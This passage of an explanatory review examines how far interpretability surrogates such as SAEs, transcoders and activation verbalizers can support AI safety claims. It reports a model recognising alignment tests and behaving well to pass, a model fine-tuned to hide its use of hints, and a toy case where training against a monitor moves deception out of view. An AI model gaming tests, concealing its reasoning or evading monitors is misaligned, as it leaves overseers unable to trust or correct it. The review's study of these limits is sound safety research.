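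Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and whether they indicated when a book was written. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

Other methods of putting activations into words also make many errors. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested several on Llama 3.1 8B, though not NLAs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best existing method scored 0.45 for recovering the gist of a short text and 0.53 for recovering details. Their own method raised both scores to about 0.62, but this gain in fidelity made the text more repetitive and so less readable. During the final stage of training, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences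 were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that one scored only 0.55 at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give, where guessing would score 0.5.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, NLAs were among the tools that gave agents no advantage in predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that an edit would change and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly identified one as the cause of the other only 0.6% of the time. The secret-word models are easier to study, since a hidden word stands out when it appears nowhere in the prompt. When the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, a description can mention it without revealing that it is the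 cause.

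## From agreement on tested inputs to behaviour on others

Nearly all the fidelity scores in earlier sections come from inputs much like those used to fit the surrogate. Safety researchers usually want to know how a model will behave on other inputs, but a surrogate that closely matches the model on familiar inputs may not match it on unfamiliar ones.

### Brackets nested more deeply than in training

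In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. When a bracket closes, the model has to choose the type that matches the most recent bracket still open. The researchers scored only cases where that open bracket was at least ten positions back.

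Their models had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appears to compute how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the open bracket. The researchers simplified the second layer's head in several ways. In one version, they collected its queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions, out of 32, along which these varied most. In another, they grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. In a third, they left the queries and keys unchanged but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

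With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's prediction on nearly 100% of strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explain the head, and would have wrongly predicted that the original fails on new patterns.

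Single-position attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which scored about 75%. There, the original gives too much attention to other brackets even when the right one scores highest, and the simplification removes this weakness. A surrogate can therefore make a model look less capable or more reliable than it is. Both mistakes matter for safety, since the missed capability could be dangerous.

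Friedman and colleagues found that the low-dimensional versions kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones. This loss can go unnoticed when the tested strings are shallow. In an extreme case, a surrogate might encode only whether each depth is odd or even, and match each closing bracket to the most recent opening bracket with the same parity. It would always be right on strings at most two deep. But after "([{<>}", the next closing bracket should be "]", to match the "[" at depth 2, and the surrogate would instead choose the "<" at depth 4, which has already closed.

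The researchers suggest two reasons for the loss. The strings used for the simplification may lack features that matter on other inputs, in which case more varied data would help. Or the features may be present but weak, so that a method that keeps the directions with the most variation discards them, and more data might not fix that. Neither reason applies to single-position attention, which isn't fitted to any data.

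They repeated the dimension-reduction test on four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. When the original model was right, the simplified models agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap between languages was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other cues in real code help to predict the bracket.

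These models are tiny, and larger ones may behave differently. The closest later work on larger models is by Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, who studied SAEs and transcoders rather than simplified attention heads. They argue that unfamiliar text changes which directions a model's activations mainly use, while the dictionary still covers the old ones. They measure the mismatch as

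gap = ‖P_new − P_dictionary‖

where each P is a matrix that projects activations onto the main directions of the new text or of the dictionary. They prove that the activation lost by projecting onto the dictionary's directions, beyond the unavoidable minimum, is at most a constant times the square of this gap.

Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On prompts designed to induce false statements, it reduced the change in loss caused by GPT-2 small's transcoder from 0.047 to 0.001 nats. For an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, it only reduced the change from 0.065 to 0.060 nats. Rotating GPT-2's dictionary without refitting it closed the gap completely, but removing the transcoder's most important features then had much less effect on the model's output than before. The gap is therefore at most part of the explanation.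 The refit also changes what each feature writes, so old descriptions may no longer apply.

Circuits can have the same problem, as Drori's pronoun circuits do. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports that circuits found in GPT-2 using one version of a prompt vary widely in faithfulness on other versions.

### What a measured level of agreement guarantees

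Suppose a surrogate g and the original model f give different outputs on a share ε of inputs. Whenever f's output is harmful, either g gives the same harmful output or the two disagree. Therefore

P(f harmful) ≤ P(g harmful) + ε

If the surrogate g is harmful on 0.1% of inputs and disagrees with the network f on 2%, then f is harmful on at most 2.1%. Most disagreements are probably harmless, but the bound counts them all as harmful. Craven and Shavlik's trees disagreed with their networks far too often for this bound to rule out a rare harm.

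The bound applies only to the mix of inputs used in testing. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as it was in testing, the share of disagreements can grow by at most a factor of k:

P(f harmful in use) ≤ P(g harmful in use) + kε

Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 100 real ones, so k is 100. If the surrogate disagrees with the original model on all of these requests and no others, ε is 0.01% in testing, but the two models disagree on 1% of real inputs.

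If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, k has no upper limit and the bound is useless. In the bracket experiment, strings with new patterns had no chance of appearing in a test of familiar patterns, so even perfect agreement on that test guaranteed nothing about them. An attacker causes the same problem by choosing the inputs. If the attacker always sends a prompt that made up one in a trillion test inputs, k is a trillion, and a surrogate that is wrong about that prompt is wrong every time.

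People also have to estimate ε from a limited sample. If the true rate of disagreement is ε, the chance that n independent inputs show no disagreement is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

The chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is about 5% when the disagreement rate ε is 3/n. If n inputs produce no disagreement, we can therefore be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million inputs, or 300 million if k is 100. A single disagreement raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. These limits hold only if developers finish the surrogate before drawing the test inputs, and if the inputs are independent, which a thousand words from one document are not.

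Anyone who runs the original model on three million inputs could also check its outputs for harm without using a surrogate. If none is harmful, the same calculation shows that the original's rate of harm is below one in a million. For this purpose, a surrogate saves work only if comparing two outputs is easier than judging whether one is harmful, or if reading the surrogate suggests which inputs to test.

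Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, applied a similar bound to real language models, using prediction loss instead of harm. They replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and derived

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + allowance for missing features

The allowance covers new text that needs SAE features outside a fixed pool, and the full bound also includes a margin for sampling error. Mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess keeps the loss finite.

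With 10,000 samples at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained an upper bound of 7.9 bits per token through the SAE. Testing the model directly gave 5.5 bits, and uniform guessing gives 17.0. At the four layers they tested from 4 to 16, the bound through the SAE would be worse than uniform guessing even with unlimited samples. They accept that direct testing gives a tighter bound, and use theirs to check whether an SAE preserves enough of the model's predictive ability to support any bound at all. Beating a uniform guess is a very weak test of that.

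None of these bounds covers a model's internal steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests looking for a theory that bounds how much a surrogate's internal computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error. The earlier sorting example shows that such a theory would need assumptions about more than outputs.

### Proofs about the original model

A proof can cover every input in a specified set, including untested ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate they are. They trained 151 one-layer models, with attention but no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

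Running a model on every input can prove this without any understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion operations, and far more for longer lists. Gross and colleagues found that the models give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

This account allows shorter proofs. One checks only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. The researchers proved that if a model is right on all such lists made from the numbers in an input, it is also right on that input. Even shorter proofs treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each, without ever varying three numbers at once.

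| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists of up to three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Vary at most two numbers at once | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the worst cases for separate parts of a model may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part adds y to the correct answer's lead over its rivals and another adds 1 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The lead is always 1, so the model is always right. But the first part's worst case is 0, when y is 0, and the second's is −9, when y is 10. A proof that treats the parts separately would add these to get a lead of −9 and have to count the model as wrong. A proof that accounts for both parts depending on the same y avoids this.

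The explanations in these proofs are simplified, as surrogates are, but the conclusions concern the original model. The proof assumes that whatever an explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Inaccuracy in the explanation therefore lowers the accuracy that researchers can prove, while in a surrogate it can go unnoticed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism, since a better one should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

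The main obstacle is noise that no one can explain. In these models, the matrix that sets the attention scores consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But that matrix is a product of several others, and simplifying each one separately leaves a small error in each. These errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the researchers had no short proof of this. When they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound was useless. The problem could be much worse in a deep network. If each of ten layers could at worst triple an error, a proof would have to allow for growth by a factor of 59,049, even if the error never grows.

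Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP block approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the block's error on every input without running all 3,481, although they aimed only to show that the error was smaller than the quantity being approximated. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of the same group-operation networks. The paper's own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones.

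Other recent guarantees are narrower. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about attention that hold for all small changes to a single input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit would stay the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it, though a circuit that is stable in this sense can still misrepresent the model.

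Researchers could also settle for accurate estimates instead of certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tries to predict a network's average output from its weights, without running it on particular inputs. This could be especially useful for rare harms, which random testing needs millions of samples to detect. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, such estimates clearly outperform random sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder to predict. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would consider just matching random sampling on it a major breakthrough.

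For language models, harm is also hard to define. Gross and colleagues' approach works for any property that can be scored precisely, such as whether a number is the largest in a list, but no one has an equally precise test for whether an answer in ordinary language is dangerous. A proof of average accuracy also allows exceptions, since a model with 95.3% proven accuracy could still be wrong on 4.7% of inputs.

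### When the original model changes

Developers often edit or fine-tune a model after researchers have fitted a surrogate to it. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, measured how well a surrogate still works after a very small change to the model. They used the existing method MEMIT to change one fact in Gemma 2 2B by adjusting weights in several MLP blocks. In one case, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the original and edited models with the same cross-layer transcoder, which other researchers had fitted to the original.

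Across 20 such edits, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including reworded ones, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Completeness is an average over nodes, so a few large errors barely lower it, and someone who checked only that score could easily miss the damage.

A test on general text would miss it too. Friedman and Song tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model's activations for Wikipedia text. They planned to stop once it performed as well on such text as it had with the original model, and it did so at the first check, after 100 steps. But the replacement score on the edited fact hardly recovered. The transcoder may still be repairable, since training on prompts about the edited fact might have worked much better.

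The damage increases with the number of edits, but not proportionally. With ten edited facts, the typical replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 for up to 1,000 facts.

A poor fit can also be a useful warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to image classifiers that use SAE features to adjust their activations. On bird photographs, an SAE with an FVU of about 1.93, worse than always predicting the average, made classification less accurate. Turning the adjustment off when FVU was high brought accuracy back towards its original level. This check needs no labels, but it detects only inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

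In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar tried to use a surrogate's errors to find what fine-tuning had changed. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned them. They then ran it with cross-layer transcoders fitted to the original model, on the theory that fine-tuning had added new computation wherever reconstruction got worse.

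Reconstruction got worse mainly in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. These findings could help an auditor decide where to look. But only about a tenth of the change was specific to hints, and the transcoders could not distinguish that part from harmless changes in the format of answers.

Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model has a mechanism for concealing hints whatever the hints contain. That conclusion is too strong, because a change in answer format would affect both conditions equally and could produce the same correlation. The method could also miss harmful fine-tuning if the new behaviour only recombined features that the transcoder already reconstructs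 well.

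## Which safety claims a surrogate can support

How closely a surrogate has to match the original model depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. If they can test the conclusion on the original, they can use the surrogate just to generate hypotheses, and a wrong hypothesis wastes little more than an experiment. If they can't, the conclusion is only as reliable as the surrogate.

### Claims that researchers can test on the original

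Researchers can test whether a model contains a mechanism for some behaviour by changing the supposed mechanism and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

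This evidence doesn't depend on how researchers found the direction, because the experiment takes place in the model itself. It needs a control, since a large enough change in any direction can make a model behave badly. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much of the 8% came from the disturbance alone. The 8% also isn't an estimate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the rate on those tests could be higher, and the tests aren't a random sample of real requests.

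A readable feature is weak evidence of a mechanism unless it has been tested with an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently readable features in transformers with random weights. A feature that seems to represent deception is therefore a reason to run an experiment, but it is not yet a finding about the model.

Predictions that a model will fail on a certain type of input are even easier to check. The OpenAI team checked one such prediction using long nested lists. Rudin gives a medical example from Zech and colleagues, who noticed that their X-ray network was responding to the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Anyone who suspects this can cover the word and see whether the predictions change. Rudin opposes surrogates for high-stakes decisions, but she accepts that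 even a surrogate would have exposed this fault.

Some inputs are hard to produce for a test. Suppose researchers predict that a model will sabotage its developer once it has real access to the company's servers. To test this, they would have to simulate the access, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave well, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Good behaviour in the test would therefore not rule out the prediction.

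### Claims that something is absent

No single experiment can show that a model has no mechanism for deception. If x is the original activation at some layer and x̂ is the surrogate's version, then

x = x̂ + e

where e is the error term. The original model's later layers read both parts, but a search through the surrogate's features covers only x̂. Such a search can support a claim of absence only if e contains nothing that contributes to deception, and if the features mean what people think they mean.

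A problem could easily go unnoticed in the parts of a model that existing surrogates leave out. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers at Anthropic, the company he co-founded, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, inspecting all of those features would cover at most about 3% of the concepts.

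A small reconstruction error is little reassurance, because averages hide rare failures. Training even encourages an SAE to leave out a mechanism that is active on one token in a million, since a dictionary entry for a more common mechanism would reduce the loss far more.

Researchers could train a probe on the error term to detect deception, but they would need labelled examples of deception. They can get some by telling a model to lie, though a model that lies without being told to may do so by a different mechanism. The jailbreak probes described earlier suggest that reconstructions can lose or obscure information relevant to safety.

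Another approach is to measure how often auditors find planted faults. In an exercise Amodei describes, a red team gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. With enough planted faults, such exercises could give a detection rate. If auditors found 20 out of 20, they could be 95% confident of missing fewer than about 14% of similar faults, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that developed on their own.

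A developer might make the more modest claim that harm is rarer than some rate, which requires a numerical bound. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would still give 100 harmful answers a day at a rate of one per million. If a surrogate never gave a harmful answer but agreed with the original on only 98% of requests, the original could give up to 2 million harmful answers a day. Compact proofs could supply a bound, but they have so far covered only very small networks.

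### Training a model against the surrogate's readings

Claims of absence become even less reliable if developers use a surrogate to train the model. Suppose they find a feature that indicates deception and penalise the model whenever that feature is active. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deception or by moving it somewhere the surrogate doesn't cover.

In a small invented example, an activation has two coordinates, a₁ and a₂. The strength of the deceptive behaviour is a₁ + a₂, and the task happens to reward a strength of 1. The surrogate reads only a₁. Training minimises

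(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² + a₁²

The model starts at (1, 0), where the surrogate's reading is 1. The minimum is at (0, 1), where the reading is 0 and the model is exactly as deceptive as before. The developers would see the feature disappear and might conclude they had fixed the problem.

In a real model, training might remove the behaviour instead, especially if it brought little reward. The surrogate's reading would be 0 in either case, so developers need other evidence to tell the two apart. They could fit a new surrogate after training, which might detect a₂. Penalising the new reading would recreate the problem, so they would need to reserve at least one surrogate only for tests. Even releasing the candidate model with the lowest reading creates a mild version of the same pressure.

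Ordinary further training may do less damage. In a discussion with readers of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expected that if a model kept learning after release, interpretations would break only if the new training used a sizeable fraction of the original compute, as long as nobody deliberately trained against the tools. Developers training at that scale would have the resources to refit their SAEs. That may be true of most features, but Friedman and Song found that editing a single fact could badly damage an attribution graph on prompts about that fact. A small change could therefore make a surrogate unreliable for the behaviour that changed.

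### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Amodei argues for interpretability partly because behavioural tests are weak. A deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they want, so questioning it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for a "brain scan" that is very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although Amodei expected a reliable scan for very advanced models to take 5 to 10 years.

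Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, once found this argument convincing but now thinks it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Superposition and the errors in existing tools prevent researchers from drawing confident conclusions even if a model doesn't try to hide its reasoning. He asks how researchers could know that they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99%. He doubts that, without a breakthrough, either approach can make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

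One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda also pointed out that an SAE's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact values of its features, much as concept scores leak. Steps that each make sense could also combine into something nobody expected. He accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might fix the leakage, but he mainly doubted whether anyone could understand a model that well.

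A different reply was that researchers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling across generations of models, not search the whole model, because each generation either helps people align the next one or secretly works against them. The trend would be much easier to measure, but the surrogate's readings could also fall because it covers less of the newer model or because developers have trained against it.

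A safe model and a dangerous one could give the same outputs on every test in a limited set, which is one argument for requiring internal evidence. But a surrogate can also fail to distinguish them, because two models can have the same readable part x̂ and different error terms.

Nanda's argument seems right about proving that a model has no problems, but it is less damaging to Amodei's proposal, because a scan can be likely to find problems without being able to rule them out. Nanda also wants to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect checks that make different mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that behavioural tests miss a fifth of deceptive models and never flag an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2.2%. Also passing an interpretability check with the same error rates lowers that chance to about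 0.4% if the two checks make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 2.2% if they miss the same models.

It is unclear how accurate such checks can be. A reader mentioned deception probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that were 95% to 99% accurate. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs with new generations of models.

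Researchers have since disagreed about what to work on. By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems and measuring the results. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's sparse-circuit project, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a network is doing, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Both approaches can produce hypotheses to test on the original network, but only a nearly complete explanation could support a claim that the network lacks a particular mechanism.

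### Deploying the readable model instead

If developers deploy the constrained model itself, the model people read is the one that runs. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong.

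Rudin expects readable models to perform well because many tasks have a large Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Limited data often can't distinguish between models that make quite different predictions. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable model. The task in a 2018 credit-scoring competition, for example, was to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well. Vidal and Ferry likewise recommend choosing among equally accurate models for qualities such as transparency.

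Rudin offers this as a plausible explanation, not a guarantee, and it is much less convincing for language models. Training runs from different random starting points can produce many models with similar losses, but they may all be unreadable. The readable language models in earlier sections were usually less capable or needed more compute, up to 1,000 times as much for models with sparse weights. Someone may yet find a more efficient design. Rudin reports that image classifiers designed to compare parts of a picture with typical examples were nearly as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

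The Rashomon argument is also a reason to distrust surrogates, because a readable model that is as accurate as a black box may work quite differently. People could reasonably deploy the readable model, but not use it to explain the black box.

Rudin's objection to surrogates with 90% agreement is too strong when researchers use them to form hypotheses and then test those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the more pragmatic view that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict and control a system. A surrogate that is wrong a tenth of the time could still lead researchers to an important mechanism. But Rudin is right that researchers need to know where a surrogate is wrong if they use it to claim that something is absent from a network.

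She also proposes a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems more useful for language models, because the reports would show how much capability a readable design gives up even when no readable model matches the black box.

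Claims of absence are still hard to support when the deployed model is itself readable. Someone has to read it, and its parts may carry more information than their labels suggest. If a sparse model had 10 million nonzero weights and each took a minute to understand, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years. AI systems could do the reading, but people would then have to trust their conclusions.

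A more optimistic possibility is that existing models are already readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If this holds generally, researchers could study the original model without a surrogate, and developers wouldn't have to give up capability.

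Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with much of the evidence that led researchers to build SAEs and transcoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons were sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly. But one neuron in the study is mainly about Colorado and has a rare "Tornado" mode, so a short description of a neuron can leave out a rare function, just as a surrogate can.

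### Surrogates that make an unfair model look fair

In the COMPAS dispute, a surrogate may have made a model seem to use race when it didn't. A company could also publish a surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair, which is called fairwashing. This can happen even when the surrogate's predictions agree closely with the model's.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 48% from group B, and the groups are the same size. A surrogate could reverse the model's approvals for 6% of group A and its rejections for 6% of group B. It would then approve 54% of each group and still agree with the model on 94% of applicants. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, a surrogate could copy every decision about group A and approve an additional 12% of group B. It would then show no gap and agree with the model on 98.8% of applicants.

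If a group makes up a share s of applicants, a surrogate that hides a gap g by changing only that group's decisions must disagree with the model on s × g of all applicants. A simple rule may not be able to change exactly the decisions needed to hide the gap, but a company could fit many surrogates that agree with the model about equally often and publish the one that looks fairest.

Other explanations can be manipulated too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Dombrowski and colleagues, who constructed inputs that left a network's output unchanged but arbitrarily altered the map of which parts of the input mattered. Rudin shows a milder problem. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so someone who saw only the map for the correct answer might wrongly think it explained the classification.

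An auditor who can see the lender's actual decisions doesn't need a surrogate to calculate approval rates. If the lender also offers a surrogate as an explanation, the auditor should ask how often it matches those decisions within each group. In the example with the smaller group B, it would match 100% of the decisions for group A but only 88% for group B. Safety auditors can likewise measure agreement separately on rare but dangerous requests.

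### How developers use this evidence

Developers already use surrogates mainly to find things to check. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used English descriptions of activations to look for safety problems, then used other methods to check what they found.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* suggests using bridges to tie a sparse model to a dense one on narrow but important tasks, such as deception, rather than explaining the whole model. A narrow surrogate should need less capacity than one that covers everything. However, researchers would have to know in advance which situations might lead to deception, and the surrogate might miss a mechanism that operates only in ones they didn't anticipate. It could help them find and test a deceptive mechanism, but it couldn't show that the model has no others.

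When developers do claim that something is absent, they rely on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The evidence comes from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the training of the models themselves, and an alignment assessment. The report describes the conclusion from each as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with the two checks on a deceptive model, combining the four kinds of evidence strengthens the case only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail together.

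For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the *Risk Report* claims only that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The more cautious claim is appropriate because tests and surrogates are most likely to miss faults that appear only in rare contexts.

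Internal evidence is becoming more necessary as models do more reasoning without writing it down. In 2025, Nanda thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early transformative systems. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

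Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An alarm from an unreliable monitor can still be useful because people can investigate it, but they can conclude much less from the absence of an alarm.

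### What a safety argument should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, how much error remains and how uncertain the result is. A developer who uses a surrogate in a safety argument should first report which inputs they used to fit it, which they used to test it, and how it performed on rare or dangerous requests. If real requests differ from the test inputs, the developer should explain why the result still applies.

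They should also report how large the error term is on the inputs that matter and how much it affects the model's predictions there. If they claim a mechanism is absent, they need to describe how they searched for it in the error term. For a graph that includes error nodes, they should report how much of the output traces back to those nodes.

The most important evidence that a mechanism exists is what happened when researchers changed it in the original model. They should report the size of the change, its side effects and the number of failed attempts. Controls, such as random directions of equal length and networks with random weights, can rule out other explanations. Reinitialising a single block, or using a partly trained copy of the model, can narrow down where and when the mechanism developed. For claims that a mechanism is absent, planted faults are more useful because they show how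 often the search misses a fault that is present.

Finally, the developer should say when they fitted the surrogate and to exactly which version of the model. If they have since edited or fine-tuned the model, they need to repeat the tests on the new version, including on prompts about whatever changed. They should also disclose whether they used the surrogate's readings to train the model or choose which version to release. If they did, they should test the model again with a surrogate that played no part in either.
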